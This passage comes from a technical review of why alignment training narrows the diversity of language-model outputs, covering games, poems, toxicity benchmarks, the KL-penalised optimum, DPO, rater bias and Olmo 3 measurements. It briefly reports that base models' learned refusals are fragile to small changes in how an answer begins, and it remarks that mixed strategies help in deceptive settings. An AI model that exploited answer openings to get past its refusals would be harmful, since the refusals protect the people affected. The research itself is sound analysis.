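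In the simplest task, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. The base models came fairly close to giving each number equally often. The aligned models deviated from equal frequencies roughly ten times as much or more, mostly because they favoured 7, which Llama-Instruct gave most of the time. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Alignment therefore seems to have magnified a human preference for 7 that was already in the corpus.

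Raising the temperature did not fix this. For the 8B models, West and Potts raised it until each aligned model had at least as much entropy as the base model, but the aligned models' outputs were still further from uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra randomness produced outputs that weren't valid numbers.

The second task asked for ten random numbers in a row, and some aligned models did better on it. In the table below, the sequence score is a chi-squared value that measures how far the overall frequencies are from equal, so lower is better. At 70B, all three Tulu models beat the base model, but their numbers were evenly spread because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while every aligned model's sequences most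 often had none.

| Model | Sequences, 8B / 70B | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B / 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 / 29.2 | −21.6 / −15.0 | 33.8 / 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 52.3 / 21.8 | −25.4 / −21.3 | −18.2 / 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | 100.8 / 22.9 | −34.9 / −34.0 | −50.0 / −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 129.1 / 18.3 | −40.1 / −33.6 | −55.2 / −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 / 43.6 | −36.9 / −50.1 | −13.0 / −38.0 |
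| Uniformly random player | – | 0 | 71.4 |

The game scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read its probabilities. The program always played the move that beat the model's most likely one, so favoring any move made the model easier to beat. In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched the place it was most likely to pick. A model equally likely to pick every place would win about 86% of the time.

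The base model had the best score in all four comparisons, and the SFT model usually came second. No model played rock-paper-scissors well. Even the 70B base model lost 49% of its rounds and won 34%. Base models typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, when the ideal is 33%. Aligned models sometimes came close to 100%, and they were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts note that this weakness may be good for safety, since mixed strategies are most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

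In a test of creative writing, the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, which were coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. People compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. They judged a base model poem the most original on all four topics. The two aligned models each won two topics for pleasantness, and together they won three of the four for overall preference. All five of Llama-Instruct's sleep poems began with the word "Softly", while the base model's five all began differently, one with "Sleep is a temporary death."

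This was a small test, with 720 comparisons, and its results reflected each model's best poem. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Readers' preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Preference training learns from judgements of this kind, so it would probably have done little to preserve originality, even though the same readers could recognise it.

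### Predicting what people do

If a base model's answers vary because it imitates people, that variety should help predict what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of open models from 23 families, each pair consisting of a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. The test data were 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games that involved bargaining over money, deciding whether to trust a seller, or negotiating a price, and in repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

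The team gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, rather than having it play, and recorded the probability it gave to tokens such as "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with the real choices. They counted a pair of models for a type of game only if both put at least 80% of their probability on the decision tokens and at least one reached a correlation of 0.3. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons.

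Of the 235 comparisons, base models won 213 and aligned models won 22. Base models led in every type of game, with scores ranging from 81–13 in the matrix games to 25–1 in negotiation, and their advantage grew with model size. Many of the pairs belong to the same family, so the results aren't fully independent, but the lead is too large and consistent for that to matter much. Base models also won under stricter and looser filters.

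Aligned models did better than base models when there was no history to take into account. They led 57 to 14 on matrix games played once, and were ahead in all 12 types of game tested. They also led 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, and were ahead in the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, aligned models led 61 to 32 in round one, but base models led 82 to 4 from round two onwards.

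Shapira and colleagues attribute the switch to which behaviour people approve of. In one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and aligned models' predictions followed it more closely than base models' did. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges. Evaluators rarely reward such behaviour, so preference training makes it less probable, while base models still reproduce it from the corpus. The pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that alignment damages models in general, because general damage would have made aligned models worse than base models at predicting one-shot games too.

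The result depends on how the prompt ends. Every standard prompt ended in a fragment of structured data with a blank for the decision. When the team used a looser ending, the base models' probability on the decision tokens fell from about 90% to below 10%. Of the 14 alternative wordings the team tried, those that removed the structure left too few usable pairs. Where the structure remained, the base models kept their lead. They won about five to one when both models received plain text, and by a similar margin when both received the aligned model's chat format, which the base models had never been trained on.

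### When the variation is noise

Those missing 90 percentage points went to tokens that weren't decisions. Sampling them would have produced varied text, which a diversity score would have counted as diversity. West and Potts dealt with the same problem by discarding answers that didn't follow the task and resampling until they had enough, so their results describe a base model with some of its noise removed.

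This noise can greatly reduce a base model's accuracy in mathematics. With an ordinary prompt, Olmo 3 7B Base solved 42% of the problems in a standard test set. When Wang and colleagues fixed only the first two tokens of its answers, so that they began like the reasoning traces in its training data, it solved 78%. The model had the ability, but many of its samples were the wrong kind of document. It did worse with two other openings that it was likely to produce by itself. After one, it gave a bare answer line with a median length of five tokens, which was right 17% of the time. After the other, it tended to restate the task, and only 6% of its answers were correct. In the example shown, it planned the steps but never calculated the result.

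An embedding model would probably place a worked solution, a bare number and a restated question far apart. To see the effect on a diversity score, suppose a base model gives ten answers to a request for advice. Six contain three different ideas between them, and the other four drift into four unrelated texts. A score that counts clusters would be seven, but the user has only three ideas to choose from. An aligned model that offered the same three ideas in ten relevant answers would score three and be just as useful.

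Base models sometimes fail to stop, which is another source of noise. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that up to 4.3% of base models' answers reached the length limit without ending, compared with none of the tuned models' answers in almost every setting.

Errors also accumulate in long answers, because one odd word makes another more likely. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's entropy on its own text with its loss on human text. The two would be equal for a model that matched the corpus perfectly. They agree for the first steps, but then the entropy per step rises as errors accumulate and the text loses coherence. Some of the diversity in long base-model answers therefore comes from these errors rather than from the variety in human writing.

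Base models also produce more noise where they have little training data. Milička and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B Base, which imitated style best in English, produced no usable Czech. Most of the base models they tried in Czech repeated fragments or switched to English.

### How the prompt shifts the risk

A prompt changes which authors are likely to have written the text so far. In the notation used above, Bayes' rule gives

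$$P(a \mid x) \propto P(x \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Suppose the complaint about the barking dog opens with a string of insults, and vindictive authors are 50 times as likely as other authors to write such an opening. Their weight rises from 3% to about 61%, and the rate of unacceptable outputs rises from 2% to about 40%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

RealToxicityPrompts, an early benchmark from 2020, measures this effect using 99,442 sentence openings taken from web pages. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which reran the benchmark on the old GPT-2 model, describes the usual scoring method, in which Google's Perspective classifier rates each continuation from 0 to 1 and a rating of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used these prompts to test a model trained on the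 Pile, a large open corpus. Its toxicity score was 88.9 after toxic openings and 44.4 after non-toxic ones. Filtering toxic pages out of the corpus made the model less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

Mendu and colleagues built a broader test from 10,376 web passages and ran it on six more recent base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. On average, the models' output was toxic for 76% of toxic openings and about 10% of safe ones. Some of the failures after non-toxic openings were false claims in a calm tone. For example, one opening included the claim that only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens until recently, and the model continued with the claim that these manufacturers had no interest in the harm to food and health.

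The team cut each passage at the point where a toxic continuation was most likely, so even the 10% is far above the rate ordinary text would produce. For toxic openings, the judge labelled the opening and continuation together, so a harmless continuation could count as a failure if the opening was bad enough. The overall rate of 26.7% depends mostly on the share of toxic prompts, which seems to have been a little under a quarter.

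In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) found an even steeper rise. The "toxicity probability" of the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 7B was 10–22% after non-toxic prompts and 96–99.5% after toxic ones. They describe this number as an average toxicity score, but it can't be, because it is higher than the maximum scores they report beside it. It is more likely the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, which is what the term usually means. The aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B had lower rates, but they also rose sharply, from 2.6% to 62.8%.

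Base models can also give unacceptable answers. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo 3 7B Base 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, eight times each, in a plain dialogue format with no sample exchanges. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and answered 27.3% harmfully. Its responses to the remaining 16% or so were neither refusals nor harmful. It also refused 5.5% of the safe requests.

A model with no alignment training refused more than half of the unsafe requests because its corpus contains refusals. Wang and colleagues found documents with typical refusal phrases in both the pretraining and the midtraining data. They did not retrain the model without these documents, so it isn't clear how much of the refusal rate comes from each stage. Choosing safety-conscious training data reduced the share of unsafe prompts that base models completed from 44% to 11% in *Safety Pretraining* (2025),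 and from 10% to 1–3% in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026).

Refusal learned in this way is fragile. Olmo answered between 0.1% and 56.5% of unsafe requests harmfully, depending on how the answer began, and even small changes in spacing and punctuation had large effects. An opening that made Olmo refuse more unsafe requests made two Qwen3 base models refuse fewer, presumably because similar words lead into different kinds of document in the Olmo and Qwen3 training data.

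## Why alignment training narrows the range of answers

A base model's answers vary because it spreads its probability over many kinds of author. Preference training moves that probability towards answers with high rewards, and the KL-penalised objective determines how far it should move. Part of the narrowing therefore follows from the objective itself. The rest comes from the training data, the people who judge the answers and the way training runs in practice.

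### The solution of the KL-penalised objective

With $\beta$ defined as before, so that a larger value means a weaker penalty, the solution of the objective is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{start}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}$$

The new probability is the old one times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled by $Z$. The proof is short. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the objective, in slightly different notation, as

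$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

Training can change only the last term, and the objective is highest when that KL divergence is zero, so the best possible model is $\pi^\star$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* explains that the formula for $\pi^\star$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward acting as the evidence.

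In this invented example, a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and the fourth, D, is unacceptable. The last column gives the effective number of outputs.

| $\beta$ | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0.8) | D (reward 0) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 17% | 1.7% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
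| 20 | 90% | 9% | 0.8% | about 1 in 2 billion | 1.4 |

At $\beta=5$, D has fallen from one answer in ten to one in a thousand, and the effective number has fallen by 1.1. Most of that fall comes from losing D, because deleting D and keeping A, B and C in their old proportions would bring the effective number down to 2.9. At $\beta=20$, the model has also lost most of its good answers.

D disappears first because its reward is much lower. An answer's odds relative to A shrink by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how far its reward is below A's. Cutting those odds a hundredfold takes a $\beta$ of 4.6 if the reward is 1.0 lower, but 46 if it is 0.1 lower. When $\beta$ is between those values, the bad answer is nearly gone, but a good answer with a reward 0.1 lower is still fairly common.

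This only works if the reward model gives the bad answer a low reward. Suppose D is a fluent, confident falsehood and gets a reward of 0.75. It still makes up 4% of answers at $\beta=5$. At $\beta=20$ its share drops to 0.15%, but the effective number of answers is only 1.4. Diversity falls in this version because the gap between the rewards of good and bad answers is small, and a better reward model would preserve more of it.

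### Designed to collapse, yet never at zero

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes diversity collapse, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power, mainly because an answer's optimal probability depends exponentially on its reward. They describe a penalty coefficient of 0.001 as common, which is $\beta=1{,}000$ in the notation used here. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

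By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) treats a KL penalty, together with a bonus for high entropy, as a way to avoid mode collapse. The formula gives this view some support because an exponential is never zero, so the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the starting model could give.

The optimum can collapse and still keep every answer possible, because these are different properties. An answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is possible, but nobody will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have a high probability, which is much more demanding than being possible. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) connects the two with a lower bound. If the best answer starts with probability $p$ and its reward leads every other answer's by at least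 $\Delta$, its final probability is at least

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

An answer with a reward lead of 0.1 reaches a probability of 99% at a $\beta$ of about 68 if it starts at 10%, and at about 184 if it starts at one in a million. At $\beta=1{,}000$, even small differences in reward therefore concentrate the probability on the highest-reward answer, almost regardless of how varied the starting model's answers were.

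The word "designed" in the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is too strong when the penalty is larger. At $\beta=5$, the example above kept three usable answers. The abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version describes concentration on one high-reward region only as a tendency under common settings.

If two answers have exactly the same reward, the exponentials cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In mathematics and code, a program typically gives every correct answer the same reward, so an unusual correct method that was 15 times rarer than the standard one remains 15 times rarer at the optimum.

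A rarer answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer has a starting probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and another has a starting probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1.0. In this section's notation, the two become equally likely at $\beta\approx7.6$, and above that value the rarer answer is more likely. The formula can therefore also flatten a distribution if the rewards favour rare answers, and deliberately changing the rewards is one method for preserving diversity.

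### Training can overshoot the optimum

To test the case of equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, training should preserve the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the starting model hardly ever gave a 2, something in the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

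Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study an idealised learner with no sampling noise and no KL penalty, which simply follows the gradient of the average reward. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

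where $a$ is an answer's reward minus the current average. The probabilities on the right-hand side are the problem. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, wrong answers make up the other 20%, and the rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the update is 0.10 for the common one and 0.06 for the rarer one. The common answer pulls ahead, and its next update is then an even larger multiple of the rarer one's.

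This is consistent with the result on ties, because a KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards its starting value and balances the drift at the optimum. If the penalty is weak, however, a real run may stop far from that balance. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under their assumptions, but the drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of the correct ones shrinks towards zero. A run that ends early can therefore keep much of its variety. They also tested the prediction in a small grid world with four equally good regions. A model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many laboratories use for language models, put most of its probability on one of them.

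An experiment on a language model supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B mathematics model for 20 passes over the same problems. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised its single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training kept rewarding the model for problems it could already solve, and those updates mostly concentrated its probability on the solutions it sampled most often. This mechanism is well supported for training in which a program checks the answers. There is less direct evidence for chat training with a learned reward model, although the algorithms are similar.

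### Mode-seeking and mode-covering divergence

An older and very common explanation relies on KL divergence not being symmetric. In Lambert's textbook account, the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, penalises the model wherever the target has probability and the model has little, which encourages the model to cover every mode, or peak, of the target. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, counts only the places where the model puts probability, so the model can cover one mode and miss the others.

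Suppose, using invented numbers, the target for a metaphor about time is "a river" 49.5% of the time, "a weaver" 49.5% and a garbled mixture of the two 1%. The table compares two imperfect models.

| Model | River | Garbled | Weaver | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that covers both metaphors, even though a third of its output is garbled, while reverse KL is lower for the model that nearly always produces the river metaphor.

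SFT minimises the forward divergence from its data, and the rewritten objective above shows that KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence from $\pi^\star$. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this difference only implies that SFT preserves diversity and reinforcement learning destroys it if the model is too limited to match its target. A model that can match its target reaches a divergence of zero in either direction, so both directions give the same solution. Language models are flexible enough to represent many modes at once, but if $\pi^\star$ has only one mode, a model that matches it perfectly will also have only one.

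Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one doesn't prevent the loss of diversity either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this change produces a different family of target distributions, and that the gradient of the resulting objective is not the gradient of a forward divergence. In their experiments, models lost diversity under both penalties. The direction of the divergence may still affect which answers a model loses first in a short training run, but it explains less of the final narrowing than the rewards and the strength of the penalty do.

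### Example answers from few sources

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to assign probability to all the common kinds of answer in its data. This does little to keep answers diverse if the data contains few kinds of answer, as when each prompt comes with a single example answer.

The Olmo 3 family provides the best evidence that the choice of training data affects how much diversity a model loses. Its Think and Instruct versions go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but on different data. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, while Instruct lost relatively more at DPO. Instruct's SFT started from the already narrowed Think checkpoint, and its broader data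 restored some of the lost diversity.

The two training recipes differed in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces and included examples of calling external tools. Karouzos and colleagues add that some of the recovery could come from retraining a collapsed model, whatever the data. They ruled out the possibility that writing out its reasoning restricts what Think can say in its final answer. When they suppressed the reasoning, diversity didn't recover on any group of tasks, and accuracy fell sharply on several.

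Differences in the data explain why other results on SFT seem to conflict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, a model can start out less or more varied than the target data, and fine-tuning can bring its diversity closer to that of the data in either case. There is therefore good evidence that narrow data causes narrowing, but not that SFT itself does.

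### DPO's pressure on rejected answers

DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen answer has gained relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected answer falls by a larger factor. If the chosen answer drops from 2% to 1% and the rejected answer from 2% to 0.01%, the ratio between them grows a hundredfold and the loss improves. About 3% of the model's probability has then moved to answers outside the comparison.

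It is also easier to reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer's probability than by raising the chosen answer's. The loss contains the logarithm of each probability, and a logarithm is steepest near zero. If the chosen answer has a probability of 1% and the rejected one 0.01%, taking a tiny amount of probability from the rejected answer reduces the loss 100 times as much as giving the same amount to the chosen one.

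A single comparison also doesn't record how close it was. The DPO loss for one pair falls from about 0.69 at the start to 0.05 when the scaled gap reaches 3 and 0.002 when it reaches 6, but it never reaches a minimum. If a judge narrowly preferred one good poem to another, and that is the only comparison between them, DPO can keep lowering the second poem's probability towards zero. In practice, small steps, early stopping and the influence of other training pairs limit this.

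The mathematics is solid, but how much of the observed narrowing it explains is uncertain. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on the suppression of rejected answers and the shift of probability to unintended ones. In their own experiments, DPO usually reduced diversity but slightly increased it on three mathematics and code tasks, where SFT had already narrowed the Think model. So the pressure on rejected answers doesn't always reduce diversity, and its effect depends on the distribution DPO starts from.

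### A slight majority among raters

Preference training usually pools the judgements of many people into one reward. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this majority into a reward gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx0.20$. Putting the gap into the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^\star(A)}{\pi^\star(B)}=\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{\beta}$$

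The model reproduces the raters' split only at $\beta=1$. It gives A 73% of the time at $\beta=5$ and 98% of the time at $\beta=20$, where almost half the raters would see their preferred answer once in 50 samples.

The reward model cannot distinguish between two explanations for the 45%, because the pooled score is the same under both. The 45% could be noise from tired raters who misread one of the answers, or it could reflect a stable minority with different values, whose view a good model should sometimes express.

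Dierking and colleagues, citing earlier work, list a slight majority preference as one source of the small reward gaps that training amplifies. Karouzos and colleagues cite a result in which training on a single reward made majority preferences almost completely dominant. This amplification is certain if training uses one pooled reward and reaches the exact optimum. Its size in a real chatbot is much harder to establish, because developers rarely publish how divided their raters were and because other rewards and data also affect the answers.

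### Raters' preference for familiar text

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all gave the same joke when Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for one about coffee: it filed a police report because it got mugged. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), they trace this sort of repetition to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Their model of the reward is

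$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $\epsilon$ is a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The probability that a base model gives to a text serves as the measure of how familiar it is. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

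$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\,e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

The exponent sharpens the starting distribution the same way a temperature below 1 would. This happens even when all the answers are equally good, in which case an unbiased reward would leave their proportions unchanged. With an exponent of 3.85, for example, three equally good answers with starting shares of 44%, 33% and 22% would end up at 71%, 24% and 5%.

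To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 when familiarity was measured with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. Increasing the difference in familiarity from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

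In a further test on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52–62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The results were weakest for human judgements of summaries, where the lowest is hard to distinguish from chance with 2,500 pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for one of the other datasets, so AI feedback doesn't avoid the bias.

Raters' preference for probable text is fairly well established, but how much it reduces diversity is less certain, because equally correct answers can differ in quality. A correct answer can ramble, for example, and raters would be right to mark it down. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, so a fair test of a judge's taste for novelty has to compare texts of equal value.

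The other reason is that *Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, the estimate has to be divided by 200 before it goes into the exponent. With $\alpha=0.57$, the exponent is then about 1.01 at $\beta=5$, which would hardly change anything, and 3.85 at $\beta=1{,}000$. The bias can therefore contribute a lot to collapse when the penalty is weak, but the measurements don't support the same conclusion for strong penalties.

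More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the raters' bias, since a larger sample only measures their taste more precisely. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would reproduce their bias. They propose verbalized sampling, which leaves the training unchanged and prompts the model for several answers with their probabilities.

### The chat template

Chat models receive each request inside a template whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the template itself narrows the answers. Five post-trained models received the same instructions with and without the template, on nine tasks that included answering everyday questions, completing stories and recommending books. At the same temperature, answers were more varied without the template in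 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average embedding distance between continuations of one set of short stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

The researchers then removed the template's structure step by step on three of the models. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased diversity only a little. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant increased it more, and the bare instruction increased it the most. The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution, especially early in the answer. Raising the temperature increased diversity both with and without the template, but less with it.

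The mixture-of-authors picture from the previous section suggests why. During post-training, the model sees the template before nearly every assistant answer, so the template becomes strong evidence that an assistant is about to write. Without it, the model again assigns some probability to the other kinds of author it learned in pretraining. The template would then trigger narrowing that the model learned in other parts of training. Karouzos and colleagues failed to restore diversity by suppressing the reasoning, which also fits this explanation, since the model presumably still answered as an assistant.

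Some of the variety that returns when the template is removed is noise. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama model with a template and then tested it without one, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and a reward model rated its answers to general questions higher when the template was used. Their diversity scores count good and bad answers alike, so they don't measure how many of the extra answers a user would want. A version of the model fine-tuned without any template scored 44% in mathematics and gave more varied answers than the templated version on all six question-answering and story tasks, though not on all of the recommendation tasks. The template's effect on measured diversity is well supported for small models from 2023 to 2025. The mathematics scores suggest that the mismatch between training and use, rather than variety itself, caused much of the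 damage to quality.

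## How much diversity alignment removes, and how much of it was useful

Alignment makes a model's answers more alike whether it removes wrong answers or good but unusual ones, but users lose something they wanted only in the second case. An ordinary diversity score falls in both. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that 7B models trained to summarise text produced summaries that varied less in both wording and meaning after PPO. Later studies have measured the loss of diversity on many more tasks and tried to work out how much of it matters.

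### The loss at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements. They compared 13 seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model, three successive stages of Think, three successive stages of Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from the base model without SFT or DPO. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from mathematics and programming to news summaries, short stories and contested questions of value. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The team removed Think's reasoning traces before scoring, so the results describe only the final answers.

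The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Instruct's SFT stage raised diversity from 38% to 62% because it started from the narrowed Think checkpoint. The Instruct row in the table shows a loss of 38 points because it compares the result with the base model.

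On average, 16 answers from the base model had a Vendi score of about 3.4, equivalent to 3.4 distinct answers, while 16 from either finished model scored about 1.8. The largest absolute drop was in short stories, from 6.9 to 2.6. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. On grade-school mathematics, the base model's answers already varied little, scoring 2.1, and Think's scored 1.3.

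Think and Instruct ended at nearly the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not the final level, and that raising that level probably requires a different training algorithm. Two lines that share a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a reinforcement learning method are limited evidence for this. A line trained on broad data from the start might have ended higher.

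The study also covers only one family of small models, all sampled at a temperature of 0.6. When the base model was sampled at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1.0, its average distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Compared with that higher figure, the finished models kept about a third of the base model's diversity. The check covered only the base model, so it doesn't show how much diversity Think or Instruct would regain at a higher temperature.

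### What RL-Zero gave up

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can leave diversity intact, because most of the RL-Zero models had barely improved on the base model. On grade-school mathematics, they solved 50–61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as a word limit, they scored 46–60%, compared with 79% for Think and 82% for Instruct. A judge model picked RL-Zero's stories over the base model's about half the time, and picked Think's and Instruct's over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

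One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did improve greatly. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, on a single attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Across all its answers, it was slightly more varied than the base model, with a distance of 0.439 against 0.411, but most of this apparent diversity came from programs that failed. Its correct programs were much more alike than the base model's. With an encoder made for code, their average distance was 0.124, compared with 0.168 for the base model and 0.126 for Think.

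Where RL-Zero became much more reliable, its good answers also became more alike, so it is not evidence that a model can become as reliable as Think and stay as varied as the base model.

### Separating removed errors from real narrowing

HumanEval is one of six tasks on which Karouzos and colleagues could check answers automatically and separate the two kinds of loss. They calculated the average distance between all of a model's answers to a prompt, $D_a$, and then between the correct ones only, $D_c$. The share of the loss that remains when only correct answers count is

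$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

The share would be zero if post-training removed only errors, because correct answers would be as varied as before. It would be 100% if correct answers had lost as much variety as answers in general. The last column below shows the share calculated with this formula from the distances reported for the finished Instruct model.

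| Task | Base, all / correct | Instruct, all / correct | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

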